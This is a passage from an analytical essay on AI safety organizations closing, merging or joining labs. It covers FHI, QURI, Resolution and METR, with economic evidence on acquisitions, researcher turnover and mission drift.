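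Oxford has only outlined its side. It told Ough that it regularly reviews how best to organize research, and Bostrom says the university told him it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI. Almost everyone else who has given an account worked at FHI, but some of them blame FHI too. Those admissions deserve more weight than the complaints about Oxford, since people seldom invent faults on their own side. Sandberg concedes that FHI neglected its relationship with the faculty and made serious missteps in communicating with the university. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who created FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter in which he called Bostrom a poor delegator who put his own research ahead of relations with Oxford. The Global Priorities Institute, a similar but more conventionally academic group in the same faculty, was still operating when Ough wrote, so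 the faculty was evidently willing to host some unusual institutes.

In January 2023, a racist email that Bostrom had sent in 1996 came to light. The university suspended him, and he could not contact his colleagues during the investigation. In August it concluded that he did not hold racist views. Bostrom says Oxford told him the email had nothing to do with the closure, which outsiders cannot check. But the scandal cannot have started the trouble, because the hiring freeze began more than two years earlier.

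FHI's senior staff looked for a way out and considered appointing a chief executive, moving to one of Oxford's colleges or to the Faculty of Physics, and leaving the university. None of this happened, and Ough reports that staff were reluctant to give up their association with Oxford. FHI's largest team, which worked on AI governance, did leave in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. It became the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Sandberg counts as a great success. The two organizations make a fairly good natural comparison because they had shared a host and a culture, though a large team with its own leader and a fashionable subject could leave more easily than the philosophers who stayed.

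Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" on FHI in 2019 or 2020. It shrank for years, and by mid-2022 its headcount was back to its 2017 level. Sandberg consoles himself that FHI did not outlive its usefulness, as organizations often do. Its ideas may have stayed useful, but the institute had arguably stopped functioning long before it closed, because it could not hire or raise money.

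Its staff moved to a range of organizations. The philosopher Toby Ord went to the Oxford Martin School, Stuart Armstrong co-founded a start-up that aims to build safe AI, and Sandberg joined a new centre for futures research. Others had gone to labs long before it closed, including Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic. We can't infer from these well-known cases what share of the 40 staff ended up in labs.

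### Two groups that ran out of money

AI Safety Support was an Australian charity's project for people trying to enter the field. It offered free coaching, a newsletter, an online community and help with fiscal sponsorship. Its head announced an indefinite pause and gave lack of funding as one of the reasons. The head later also cited burnout and said the organization had run out of money while waiting for a decision from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that supports many small AI safety projects. By then the head no longer wanted to run it, even with full funding.

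The wait also led a private donor, who could have paid for a whole year, to hold back. The donor assumed that the fund had not decided because it had doubts about the project. In fact the fund was short of money, and it would already have rejected the application if it had fallen below the fund's usual standard. The applicant could not correct the donor's mistake because nobody had told the applicant about the shortage either. This is one party's account, but it is plausible because donors in this field watch each other closely.

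The closure was also less complete than it sounded in the announcement. The charity kept supporting its other projects, the online community stayed open, and the head started a new organization. This outcome is close to what Searing called "reincarnation".

Arkose tried to draw experienced machine learning professionals into safety research. Between December 2023 and June 2025, its staff held one-on-one calls with 311 of them, and 78% said the first call had sped up their involvement. Arkose then announced that it was closing for lack of funding, having applied to the major funders for a year. The 78% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Arkose was asking people about help it had just given them, and some would have moved into the field at the same speed without a call. Funders may have discounted the figure for the same reasons.

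Yet AI safety as a whole was not short of money. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. Arkose was looking for money while one of the field's biggest funders doubled its giving. In such a case, "lack of funding" can mean that several well-informed funders thought the money would do more good elsewhere, which a board ought to take seriously. It can also mean that nobody had time to look properly, and Coefficient Giving says staff time is its main constraint. An applicant who receives a rejection without reasons can't tell which happened, though the right response depends on it.

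### QURI and a job at Google DeepMind

The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) made software for reasoning about uncertain numbers. Its best-known products are Guesstimate, a spreadsheet that accepts ranges in place of single figures, and Squiggle, a programming language for estimates. A former FHI staff member founded it in 2019. It employed a researcher for a few years and then a software engineer, but in its final year the founder mostly worked alone.

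In 2026 QURI's founder took an AI safety job at Google DeepMind and put QURI into what the announcement calls "maintenance mode". The founder had felt held back by small computing budgets and was increasingly worried that advanced AI would arrive soon. After long deliberation, the founder judged that the job had a higher expected value than continuing at QURI. DeepMind hired only the founder and bought nothing from QURI, which was left without a full-time employee.

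The founder wound the organization down with some care. Guesstimate, Squiggle's online platform and a newer tool will keep running, with security updates and a couple of part-time contractors. Money already committed covers servers, upkeep and bookkeeping for at least four years. Two other products, which had not worked for some time, will shut down. The founder remains president of the board and has released many unpublished drafts. Small research groups could copy most of this cheaply, since maintaining finished software costs far less than developing it.

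In reply to readers' questions, QURI's founder said that raising money had never been easy, even though QURI mostly asked for much less than $1 million. Two funders had taken an interest in its kind of work, but both had closed the relevant programmes fairly quickly. The announcement left this out, so on its own it makes QURI look like a healthy organization that lost its founder to a lab. With the later comments, the case looks partly like a funding failure, because a richer QURI could have bought more computing power and hired colleagues, which might have made the job offer less attractive.

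One reader offered to take over QURI. The founder was happy to talk but doubted that there was much to take over, since QURI had no staff, a simple brand and hardly any intellectual property. In the first section's rough comparison, s was close to zero because the founder went to Google DeepMind to do different work. The move therefore made sense only if the new job was worth more than everything QURI would have gone on to do. The founder thought it was, but outsiders can't check that judgment.

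Larger groups can lose a researcher and carry on. One researcher who moved from Redwood to Anthropic said after a year that their output had been relatively low, mostly because they lacked projects with good enough core ideas. They proposed collaborating more closely with two former colleagues at Redwood. They have also described working on projects at Anthropic that would be hard to do anywhere else. Redwood, meanwhile, has grown, and Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million for it over two years.

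### Resolution's case for size

In June 2026, researchers from Timaeus, a small nonprofit, and the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team launched Sequent. Two weeks later it changed its name to Resolution because, according to its announcement *We're changing our name*, a friend had founded a software verification company called Sequent about a month earlier.

Three of the new organization's seven founders came from the AI Security Institute, a government body that continues without them, so the launch wasn't strictly a merger, although it resembles one and people describe it that way. The Institute lost its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and several members of a team that had run a £30 million research programme. The other four founders came from Timaeus, including its head of research, Daniel Murfet, who had given up a tenured post in mathematics to work there. The launch announcement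 lists people but not legal entities, so it's unclear from the announcement whether Timaeus has dissolved or what happened to its grants.

Resolution attributes its timing to the prospect of superintelligence within a few years and to recent progress in coding agents and AI mathematics, which made automated alignment research look feasible. Irving also writes in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving the institute for family reasons, to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area, where he would start a nonprofit. The strategic argument for Resolution may still be right, but it was not the only cause, and a similar team whose leader had wanted to stay in London might never have left government.

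Part of the argument is that the two groups could do some research only together. Timaeus uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how neural networks change during training. The government team worked on scalable oversight, the use of AI systems to help supervise other AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Singular learning theory might show which moments and settings in training most affect a model's behaviour. It can't show what behaviour to aim for, so scalable oversight would be needed for that.

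Learning theory could in turn help with scalable oversight. In one method, debate, two models argue in front of a judge, and theorists try to design rules under which honest argument wins if both models play as well as possible. A proof that the rules work is useless if ordinary training never produces models that play that well. Learning theory might show whether training can produce them.

This is a good reason for the two groups to talk constantly, but a somewhat weaker one for them to share an employer. They discovered how well their work fitted together while they were still in separate organizations. Like most of the Chicago mergers, this one followed earlier collaboration. That collaboration is evidence that the partners suit each other, but also that they could cooperate without merging.

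Security is a more practical reason to merge. Labs now withhold some of their strongest models, and Resolution expects them to share these models only with groups that can keep them secure. Much of the cost of security is fixed. If adequate security cost $5 million a year (an invented figure), a group of ten researchers would pay $500,000 per researcher, while a group of 60 would pay about $83,000. Small groups could be unable to afford this and so get no access.

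Resolution also wants AI systems to do much of the research, which requires engineers and a lot of computing power. Irving told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that runs a podcast, that theory may be easier to automate than experiments because a computer can check a proof. Resolution's proofs will concern simplified models of training, so even a correct one will need experiments to back it up. The founders are not confident that automation will work in time.

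The founders also describe Resolution as a portfolio of bets, none of which is very likely to succeed on its own. If it has six research areas, each with an independent 15% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.85⁶, or about 62%. Six separate organizations would have the same chance. Combining them may even reduce it, since areas that share a chief scientist and a funder are more likely to fail together. The portfolio argument therefore supports funding six teams, but the case for putting them in one organization has to rest on interaction, security and automation.

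### How Resolution is organized and paid for

Resolution has chosen a federated structure to keep the benefits of small teams. A handful of research directors each control the direction, culture and hiring of their own area, and all of them report to Irving. FHI tried something similar when it expanded, letting people set up subgroups with wide autonomy. Sandberg concludes that FHI somewhat failed to replace its early informality with a structure that suited its size. Resolution may reach FHI's size quickly. At its launch it planned for 40–80 full-time staff within two years, but a later job advertisement on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board described it as growing to more than 60 in six months.

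Of the reported $160 million in initial funding for Resolution, $108 million is a base grant and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Coefficient Giving confirms the total and says the grant is its largest ever for AI safety. The base grant alone meets the $100–150 million target the founders set at launch.

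Resolution says that its grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) dates the announcement to the week of 10 July, so the first conversation took place by the end of May, before the public launch. AI Safety Support, by contrast, ran out of money while waiting for an answer about a far smaller sum.

The condition about hiring looks sensible, since the same foundation once gave FHI more money than FHI could use to hire staff. Concentrated funding is a bigger worry. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now, and it also backs Redwood and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Resolution hopes to find other donors once it has results to show.

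Resolution's founders say they do not plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring, and they worry that this will leave fewer openings for such people. They also acknowledge that they are competing with smaller organizations for experienced researchers. To offset these effects, they offer a small budget for grants to others, advocacy for small groups with funders and, where security allows, shared tools for automated research. These admissions are believable because they go against Resolution's interests, but nobody has measured the harm, and most of the remedies are still only plans.

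### From MIRI to Resolution

Later in 2026 Resolution took in another group. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen announced that he would join Resolution with Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. Agent foundations research aims to develop a basic theory of minds for reasoning about how a superintelligent system would behave after it had learned a great deal, modified itself and dealt with other agents. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organizations, built up the field, and Demski, Eisenstat and Garrabrant all worked on it there. MIRI has since turned mainly to public communication and policy.

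Gillen writes that the new team will continue in the spirit of the MIRI team, starting with projects on concepts, trust and the foundations of game theory. Some of the old team's people and agenda have therefore continued outside MIRI. But the announcement doesn't explain why the old team ended or what its members did before the new one started, so it can't show how much work they lost.

In the announcement, Gillen also says he thinks most AI safety work, including his own, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and that slowing or stopping the race towards it is generally more important. He joined Resolution partly to find out whether AI can speed up his team's research. He worried that Resolution's automation work might help make AI more capable, though his best guess is that it won't. He adds that by joining, his team is not endorsing everything else Resolution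 does.

Resolution seems to be trying to avoid having a single public voice. It is letting a team disagree in public from its first day, and it plans to publish some of the internal discussions. If that lasts, federation will have preserved the public disagreement that mergers usually end. This openness will be hardest to maintain when a team's criticism is inconvenient, for instance when Resolution wants access to a lab's models while one of its own teams is calling for the lab to stop. The agent foundations team also plans to take interns and junior researchers eventually, which would relax the hiring policy that the founders announced in June.

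### Leaving a parent organization, or a lab

METR did the opposite in 2023 and left the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical work on alignment. METR called this the end of an incubation period, which suggests that the split was planned and not the result of a disagreement, though organizations rarely make such disagreements public.

The split is easy to understand, because testing labs' models takes engineers, computing power and working relations with the labs, while trying to prove theorems takes little of these. Pooling resources would have saved the two halves less than it might save Resolution's teams, and an evaluator with its own board can set its own rules about money and conflicts of interest. Both halves have since done well. METR has raised tens of millions of dollars, and Resolution's founders mention ARC among the theory groups that are now expanding.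 METR and the Centre for the Governance of AI both flourished as spin-outs, but failed spin-outs would be harder to notice, so these two cases don't show that leaving a parent is usually wise.

Researchers also move from labs to independent groups and government. Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he joined the government. At OpenAI he hired Beth Barnes, who later led the evaluation project that became METR. Coefficient Giving thinks many people, especially staff at frontier AI companies, could achieve more by starting their own projects, and it has launched a programme called Project Tailwind to find and fund them. An independent group that loses a researcher to a lab may therefore get that person back, or other lab staff may leave to start new groups.

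### Comparing the reasons

In several of these cases, a second source or later conversation gave a cause that the main announcement omitted or barely mentioned.

| Case | Reason in the main announcement | What emerged elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| FHI closes | Administrative obstacles in its faculty | FHI's own neglect of the relationship, and complaints about its management |
| AI Safety Support pauses | Lack of funds, among other factors | Burnout, and a long wait for a funder that was itself short of money |
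| QURI stops new work | Small computing budgets, short timelines and a job offer | Years of difficult fundraising |
| Resolution forms | Gains from size and from combining fields | Its chief scientist was moving to California for family reasons |

Someone who writes a closing announcement wants to thank people, protect the staff's prospects and stay on good terms with funders. Listing grievances helps with none of these, so leaving them out need not be dishonest. Similarly, former insiders in Minneapolis–St. Paul rarely gave a single cause. Any count of causes based on announcements alone will therefore overstate the role of strategic decisions and understate that of fatigue and disappointment.

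Such a count would be nearly worthless. Two of the four organizations that closed gave lack of money as a main reason. Even if the four were a random sample of all closures in the field, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 7% to 93%. The sample is not random, because it includes only organizations whose founders or friends cared enough to write something down and misses groups that stopped answering email.

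Cases of groups refusing a lab's offer are missing too. The most useful comparison for a group with such an offer would be a similar group that turned one down, but neither side gains much by publicizing a refusal. Even Resolution's founders, who have explained why they did not join a lab, discuss joining one as a general alternative and mention no particular offer.

A single case can disprove a rule. FHI closed with millions in the bank, so large reserves don't guarantee that a group will survive. Arkose shows that a group can fail to raise money even in a boom. QURI's users kept their software after its founder left, so an organization can lose its only full-time employee without abandoning the people who depend on it. Resolution can't yet disprove any rule about mergers, because it was only about six months old at the end of 2026 and most of what is known about it is what its founders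 hope to do.

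## Staff turnover and research output after companies absorb research groups

Nobody can observe what QURI would have become if its founder had not left for Google DeepMind. Economists who study takeovers have the same problem, but with thousands of cases they can compare the people and projects that a company absorbed with similar ones that it didn't. Most find that staff who join through an acquisition leave sooner than other new hires, and that researchers produce less after their employer is bought. Both findings come from ordinary companies, and neither applies straightforwardly to a safety team that decides to join a lab.

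### Why people leave after a purchase

Kim (2020), in *Organizational Mismatch*, found that 34% of staff at high-tech start-ups left in the first year after another company bought their employer, compared with 12% of similar people who took ordinary jobs with the same buyers in the same year. Kim used US Census records to follow about 230,000 staff from 3,700 start-ups bought between 1990 and 2011, and 1.6 million ordinary hires. The comparison matched people in the two groups on earnings, age and gender.

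Kim's explanation is that ordinary hires chose the company and acquired employees did not. People who apply for a job have usually considered the employer's faults and accepted them. When a start-up is sold, the founders and early investors negotiate the deal, and the rest of the staff often learn who the buyer is only afterward. Some end up at a company they would never have applied to. They tend to realize this quickly, which would explain why the gap between the groups shrinks over the next two years.

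Kim tested the idea by scoring each company on how often its former staff had moved to start-ups rather than established firms. Staff were mismatched if their old employer scored higher than the buyer. Mismatched staff who joined through an acquisition left considerably more often than other acquired staff, but mismatch made almost no difference among ordinary hires. This is fairly good evidence that choosing one's new employer matters, because if people from entrepreneurial firms were simply restless, ordinary hires from those firms should also have left sooner.

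Selection could still produce some of the gap. A company screens its ordinary hires but takes on a start-up's staff with little screening, and may later dismiss those it would never have hired. Kim could not tell dismissals from resignations, but tried to limit the problem by dropping the roughly 10% of start-up staff who did not work for the buyer for at least two quarters. Kim also checked that leavers from both groups were about equally likely to become unemployed.

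Comparing acquired staff with the buyer's other recruits also helps a buyer judge whether purchasing a team is a worse way to recruit than advertising jobs. It doesn't show how many of the acquired staff would have left their research group anyway, which the group's board would rather know.

High earners were more likely than their colleagues to leave after an acquisition, but only from the second year on. Kim suspects they were waiting for their shares to vest. If a lab pays partly in shares, keeping a whole team for the first year may therefore be only weak evidence that its members will stay.

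Staff losses vary between acquisitions. The published version of *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* (Kim, 2024) found a smaller turnover gap for people who had been at the start-up longer, where the founders stayed, and where the buyer kept the start-up as a separate unit. *Acqui-hires*, a study of companies bought for their teams, similarly links early founder departures to a poor fit between what the team knows and how the buyer integrates it. But buyers may keep a unit separate because it is doing well, in which case the separation is partly a result of its success.

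People who leave may keep pursuing their ideas elsewhere. *Startup Acquisitions, Relocation, and Employee Entrepreneurship* (Kim, 2020) finds that an acquisition substantially raises the rate at which a start-up's employees start their own companies, perhaps because the new owner does not give their ideas priority. If a safety researcher quits a lab to start an independent group, the lab loses a researcher, but the field may not be worse off.

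### What happens to the research of those who stay

Seru (2014), in *Firm Boundaries Matter*, compared companies that had merged with companies whose friendly mergers had collapsed for reasons unrelated to the target's research, such as the stock market crash of 1987. Seru identified those reasons from news reports. Firms may sell themselves just after their research has peaked, but that should affect both groups about equally. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for charities.

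Seru measured the novelty of a firm's research by how often later patents cited its own. Novelty fell by about 60% after a merger, relative to the firms whose deals had collapsed. The drop came from diversifying mergers, in which the buyer was in a different line of business. Inventors left both groups of firms at similar rates, but the average inventor's impact fell by more than half in the merged firms. Retaining a group's researchers therefore does not guarantee that their work will keep its impact.

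The proposed explanation for the drop is competition for money inside a large company. Researchers know far more about their own projects than managers at headquarters do, and they have a reason to oversell them if their budget is at risk. Managers who expect this become wary of novel projects, which are the hardest to judge from outside. Seru found a larger drop where the buyer already moved money actively between its divisions. Buyers also tended to set up more joint ventures and alliances after these mergers, possibly because they knew that uncertain research does better outside the company's direct control. Employee-like access is a roughly similar arrangement, so this is a small point in its favour.

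One weakness is that Seru had to judge which deals collapsed by accident. The fall in the target's own patents may also overstate the loss if its knowledge spreads through the buyer. Koh, Wang and You (2020) also used withdrawn mergers and found the same decline in acquired firms, but research productivity rose for the buyer and for the combined firm. In AI safety, the hopeful case for joining a lab would be that the team produces less under its own name but helps the lab's other researchers do better work.

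*The impact of acquisitions on the productivity of inventors at semiconductor firms* (Kapoor and Lim, 2007) examined inventors' output after their firms were bought. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Buying companies for new competencies*, the study covered 54 American acquisitions from 1991 to 1998 and compared inventors at the acquired firms with inventors at similar firms that had stayed independent and with the buyers' own inventors. Inventors at the acquired firms were less productive than those at independent firms for all five years after the acquisition. They were also less productive than the buyers' own inventors for the first two years, but equally productive in the third.

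The inventors seem to have recovered from the disruption, but only to the level of output of a large company, not a small one. Kapoor attributes the lasting part of the loss to weaker incentives, since people in a big firm have less control over their work and a smaller share in its profits. Another possible explanation is that the owners sold because they could see their inventors running out of ideas, which matching on past patents would not reveal. But a firm short of ideas would have no particular reason to settle at its buyer's level of output.

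Inventors at acquired firms did better when the two firms had similar routines and moderately overlapping skills, and when their own firm was large relative to the buyer. A twenty-person safety group that joins a lab with thousands of employees lacks that size advantage.

*The Impact of Acquisitions in the Biotechnology Sector on R&D Productivity* (2022) reports that most earlier research also found lower productivity after a takeover. Some of this decline could be only apparent, because in patent data an inventor who moves into a role that produces no patents looks the same as one who has stopped having ideas.

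### Dropped projects and changed topics

Buyers sometimes want a project to stop. In the mid-2000s, the drug company Questcor was the only seller of a type of hormone drug used to treat infantile spasms and other conditions. A competing drug, Synacthen, was then starting development for the American market. Questcor bought the US rights to Synacthen in 2013 and did not develop it.

Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, looked for this pattern in 16,015 drug projects that began between 1989 and 2010. They counted a project as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project for the same condition that worked in the same way. A company has less reason than an independent owner to finish developing a new drug that would take sales from the company's existing one.

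| Who owns the project | Chance of a recorded development step in a given year |
|---|---|
| Original owner | 19.9% |
| Buyer without an overlapping drug | 17.5% |
| Buyer with an overlapping drug | 13.4% |

To estimate how many purchases were meant to kill a project, Cunningham and colleagues assumed that overlapping purchases are a mix of pure kills, with no chance of development, and ordinary purchases, with a 17.5% chance. The rate for overlapping purchases was 13.4%, which is 23.4% lower than 17.5%, so 23.4% of them would be kills. Since 22.7% of the purchased projects overlapped, killer acquisitions make up about 5.3% of all purchases. The estimate rises to 7.4% if ordinary purchases are assumed to have a 19.9% chance of development. On either assumption, more than 90% of purchases have some other purpose.

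Cunningham and colleagues found evidence against the most innocent explanation for the drop in development, that buyers pick up failing projects cheaply or keep only the best of several. Projects hadn't slowed before the purchase, buyers got no discount, and the result was much the same for firms with a single drug. The drop was concentrated where there were few competing drugs and where the buyer's own patent had a long time to run. Purchases of overlapping firms also bunched just below the deal size that triggers antitrust review. A buyer that knows the disease well may still be better at spotting a hopeless drug, so some of the terminations may have been sensible, but this wouldn't explain the bunching.

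Only 22% of the inventors at the acquired firms went to work for the buyer. Their average output fell from 4.57 patents in the five years before the purchase to 3.16 in the five years after, a drop of about 30%. Average output among those who went elsewhere fell from 4.36 to 4.09. The two groups had similar records beforehand, but inventors weren't assigned to the groups at random, and those with the best prospects may have left.

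Outside safety groups rarely compete with a product the lab sells, but an evaluator that joins a lab can no longer independently publish unfavorable results about the models it sells. This gives the lab an incentive similar to Questcor's, although none of these studies tests whether labs act on it. A lab may also drop work for the more ordinary reason that it already has a team on the same problem and has little reason to pay for two.

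Work can also change direction without anyone cancelling it. *Specialized Investments and Firms' Boundaries* compares the text of patents that the same lead inventors filed before and after a merger. Their patents became 28.9% to 46.8% more specific to the work of the buyer's inventors, relative to companies that might have bought the firm but did not. The merger may not have caused all of this change, because a company may choose a target that is already moving towards its own line of work. Still, of the takeover studies, this one comes closest to measuring whether people continue their earlier work.

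### AI researchers who leave universities for companies

Academics who take jobs at companies such as Google choose to move, so their moves are a closer parallel to safety researchers joining labs. Such moves are also common. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publication records to Census employment data for 42,000 AI researchers. The share of AI researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% by 2019, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the paper, *Attention and Money Is All You Need*.

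After a permanent move to industry, researchers wrote on average 65% fewer papers a year and obtained more than six times as many patents. Their earnings rose by 63% relative to similar people who changed jobs within academia. Akcigit and colleagues interpret these changes as a shift from open science to proprietary innovation. Some of the fall in papers probably reflects who moves, because researchers who are tired of writing papers have more reason to take a job that doesn't require them. Counting only permanent moves adds to this, since it leaves out people who went back to a university because they missed publishing.

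Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, studied how often AI researchers were cited after moving from academia to industry. They matched each mover with an academic who had stayed, using field, gender, length of record, and average yearly papers and citations. They assigned the academic a fictitious moving date at the same career point and compared the two after that date. The movers' citation rank rose at first, then declined as they spent more time in industry.

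This result could arise in at least two ways even if industry had no effect. First, companies want rising stars. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* cites a model in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times as likely to move the following year as ten-year veterans with average citations. A rising star can have the same average record as a steady performer, but may climb a little further and then fall back wherever they work. Second, the early rise could come from papers that the movers finished at university and published after they left.

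Another problem is that Jurowetzki and colleagues identified employers from the affiliations printed on papers, so they would have missed the move of anyone who joined a company and never published again. Akcigit and colleagues avoided this by using employment records. They found that movers became 30 percentage points less likely to publish anything in a given year, which suggests that the omission matters.

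A 2025 follow-up with some of the same authors, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, used a different database and again found lower novelty and impact after the move. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of research on the subject, lists the follow-up's sample as 1.7 million papers and 143,000 researchers. Researchers who had spent longer in industry also produced less disruptive work, meaning roughly that later papers were less likely to cite it in place of the older work it built on. The larger sample makes chance a less likely explanation but does not correct for the selection of rising stars.

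Papers are becoming a worse measure of companies' research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the share of industry-funded papers at leading AI venues has fallen by 14% since 2020, and suggests that large companies may be publishing more through their own channels. Judging a lab's safety team by its conference papers could therefore miss much of its public work, as well as whatever the lab keeps private.

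Departures also affect the people left behind. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarizes a study by Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin of 221 professors at North American universities who took industry jobs between 2004 and 2018. A one-standard-deviation increase in departures of tenured professors reduced the number of future AI entrepreneurs among a university's graduates by 13%. Gofman and Jin call the effect causal, though a department in decline might lose both its professors and its most ambitious students. Entrepreneurship is an odd measure to apply to AI safety, but safety groups also lose supervisors. When a senior researcher leaves a small group, its junior staff may get less done, and the rough formula for comparing options omits this loss.

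### How far the results apply to a safety team

For a single researcher who accepts a lab's offer, Kim's 12% is a better guide than the 34%. A team that moves together falls somewhere between the two. Its leaders have a real choice because they negotiate the terms. Its junior members can refuse, but they may feel they have to follow if the organization will close once the others leave. Kim's explanation implies that these junior members would be the first to leave the lab. It would be sensible to tell everyone early, let each person talk to the lab alone, and help those who decline find work elsewhere.

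Retention figures also look better when moves are voluntary, because people who dislike the lab mostly decline to join and so are not counted among those who quit in the first year. If three members of a ten-person group leave before the move and the other seven join the lab and stay, the lab can report perfect retention, even though the group has lost as many people as if all ten had moved and three had resigned.

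Patents and citations are poor measures of how well a safety team does its job. The team's most valuable work in a year might be finding a flaw in a monitoring system and getting it fixed before a release, without producing a paper or patent. A heavily cited paper might improve a model's sales more than its safety. The fall in publication still matters for outside researchers, because they can't build on work they never see.

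The drug inventors' patents don't give a reliable estimate of k × s, the productivity gain multiplied by the share of the original work that continues. The inventors' output after the purchase fell to 69% of its earlier level (3.16/4.57). Some of those patents may have been on new topics that the buyer preferred, in which case less than 69% of the original work continued. Other work may have gone into products or trade secrets, in which case the figure is too low. The output of inventors who went elsewhere also fell, to 94%, so some of the decline would probably have happened anyway.

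The studies are even less informative about k alone. A semiconductor firm in the 1990s could offer new staff money and equipment, but nothing quite like an unreleased frontier model, which outsiders can't buy at any price. So k could be large for safety research that needs such a model. But someone who expects k = 2 is predicting the opposite of what happened to most of these inventors, and should be able to name the experiments that only the lab makes possible. There may be no such experiments for theoretical work, which needs little access.

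The results suggest that s is lower when the team's subject is far from the lab's main business and when the team has to compete with other divisions for resources. Safety teams may well face both conditions, since they need computing power that the lab could use to train or sell its models. The inventors in Kapoor and Lim's study also took about two years to catch up with their new colleagues, and a researcher who joins a lab because advanced AI may arrive soon might not have that long.

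## How an organization's mission changes after absorption

Mission drift is a lasting shift in what an organization or team works towards, away from its stated purpose. It can happen to a safety team that moves into a lab even if the team keeps every member and publishes as many papers as before. In the rough comparison of options, drift lowers s, the share of the original work that continues. It is harder to spot than a resignation because it usually comes from a series of small decisions, most of which look sensible at the time.

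### Drift or a change of plan

Scholars disagree about whether mission drift is bad. According to *Anchors Aweigh* (Grimes, Williams and Zhao, 2019), some earlier researchers argued that an organization that acts against its mission loses its supporters' commitment and damages its reputation. Others argued that it sometimes has to do so to adapt and survive. In an article for investors, Grimes (2019) says drift can be good or bad, and calls the idea that new directions do damage "a lazy and often false assumption".

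Suppose a team is studying whether models hide their aims. If its method fails and it tries another, it has changed its plan but not its purpose. But if a product manager asks it to make a chatbot refuse fewer harmless requests, and that becomes its work, its purpose has changed. Many real cases are less clear, such as when a team drops long-term theory to test the safeguards on a model due out next month.

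A reasonable test for mission drift is whether the team would have made the same change outside the lab if it had known the same facts. A lab can give a team a good reason to change course by showing it something outsiders have not seen. The change is drift if the team made it to protect its budget or promotions. Nobody can apply the test perfectly, since people who have given way to pressure often believe that the evidence persuaded them. The test is easier to apply if the team wrote down before the move what would make it drop each project.

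*Anchors Aweigh?* (Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz, 2020) objects that Grimes and colleagues treat a mission as one overriding purpose, when many organizations have several. The objection matters here because almost anything a lab's safety team does could count as "making AI safe", so a team with that mission could drift without contradicting it. The team would do better to state which questions it means to answer and how much of its time it should spend on them.

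### How it happens

Most of the other pressures come from the team's dependence on the new owner's money. An independent group with five funders can survive falling out with one of them. A team inside a lab has a single funder, which also employs everyone on the team. Even without threats from managers, a team that has to ask for computing power every few months soon learns which projects get it and proposes more of those. Outsiders can't see this happening, because the team stops proposing the other projects and the lab never has to reject them.

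The lab also brings its own measures of success. *The governance of social enterprises* (Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair, 2014) examines organizations that pursue a social mission through business. They must answer for both social and financial results, and to more than one group with a claim on them. Financial results are usually easier to count, so they tend to get more attention unless the board deliberately protects the social ones.

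Ebrahim and colleagues distinguish two types of social enterprise. As Wolf and Mair (2019) explain, a "differentiated" one earns money through one activity and serves its mission through another, while an "integrated" one does both through the same activity. A safety team could fit either description. Theorists who study superintelligence earn the lab nothing, so the lab can cut their work without losing sales. A team that makes models follow instructions more reliably improves the product, so its budget is safer, but it may come to judge its work by whether it pleases customers.

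Urgent work can take over a team's time without anyone deciding to change its agenda. If a lab releases four models a year and borrows a team for six weeks before each release, that takes 24 of the team's 52 weeks, and s falls to about 0.54. Some of the borrowed time may do more good than the research it replaced, which would justify the change. But each request comes with a deadline, which leaves little time to compare the two.

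Hiring and departures can change a team's mission even if no member changes their mind. If a quarter of a 20-person team leaves and is replaced each year, only about six of the original members remain after four years (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32), and the lab will have helped choose the rest. The change is faster if the people most attached to the old mission leave first, which is plausible given Kim's finding that mismatched staff left sooner after an acquisition. *Understanding and combating mission drift in social enterprises* (Cornforth, 2014) lists careful selection and socialization of staff among the ways to prevent drift, but a lab that controls hiring can also use selection to shift the team towards its own mission.

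Labs have good reasons to review papers before publication, such as protecting trade secrets and keeping dangerous details private. Review also affects what researchers choose to study. Someone who expects to spend three months arguing over an unflattering result may pick another topic, so a count of blocked papers would understate the effect of review.

Finally, the team loses its power to leave as a group. The board of an independent organization controls its money, name and equipment, and can end a partnership that has gone wrong. After absorption, each researcher can still resign, but the budget and unpublished results stay with the lab. A lab can replace one person who resigns in protest. It would have to take a joint threat from the whole team more seriously, but the members would need to agree and have somewhere to go. The governance team that left FHI in 2021 had both agreement and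 a place to go. Without these, a team will struggle to reverse any of the other changes.

### Evidence from microfinance

Mission drift is hard to measure in most fields, but in microfinance the average loan size gives a rough measure. Microfinance institutions make small loans to poor people, especially rural women, who have little access to ordinary credit. Critics say these lenders shift to better-off customers as they grow. Those customers borrow more, so a rise in the average loan may indicate drift.

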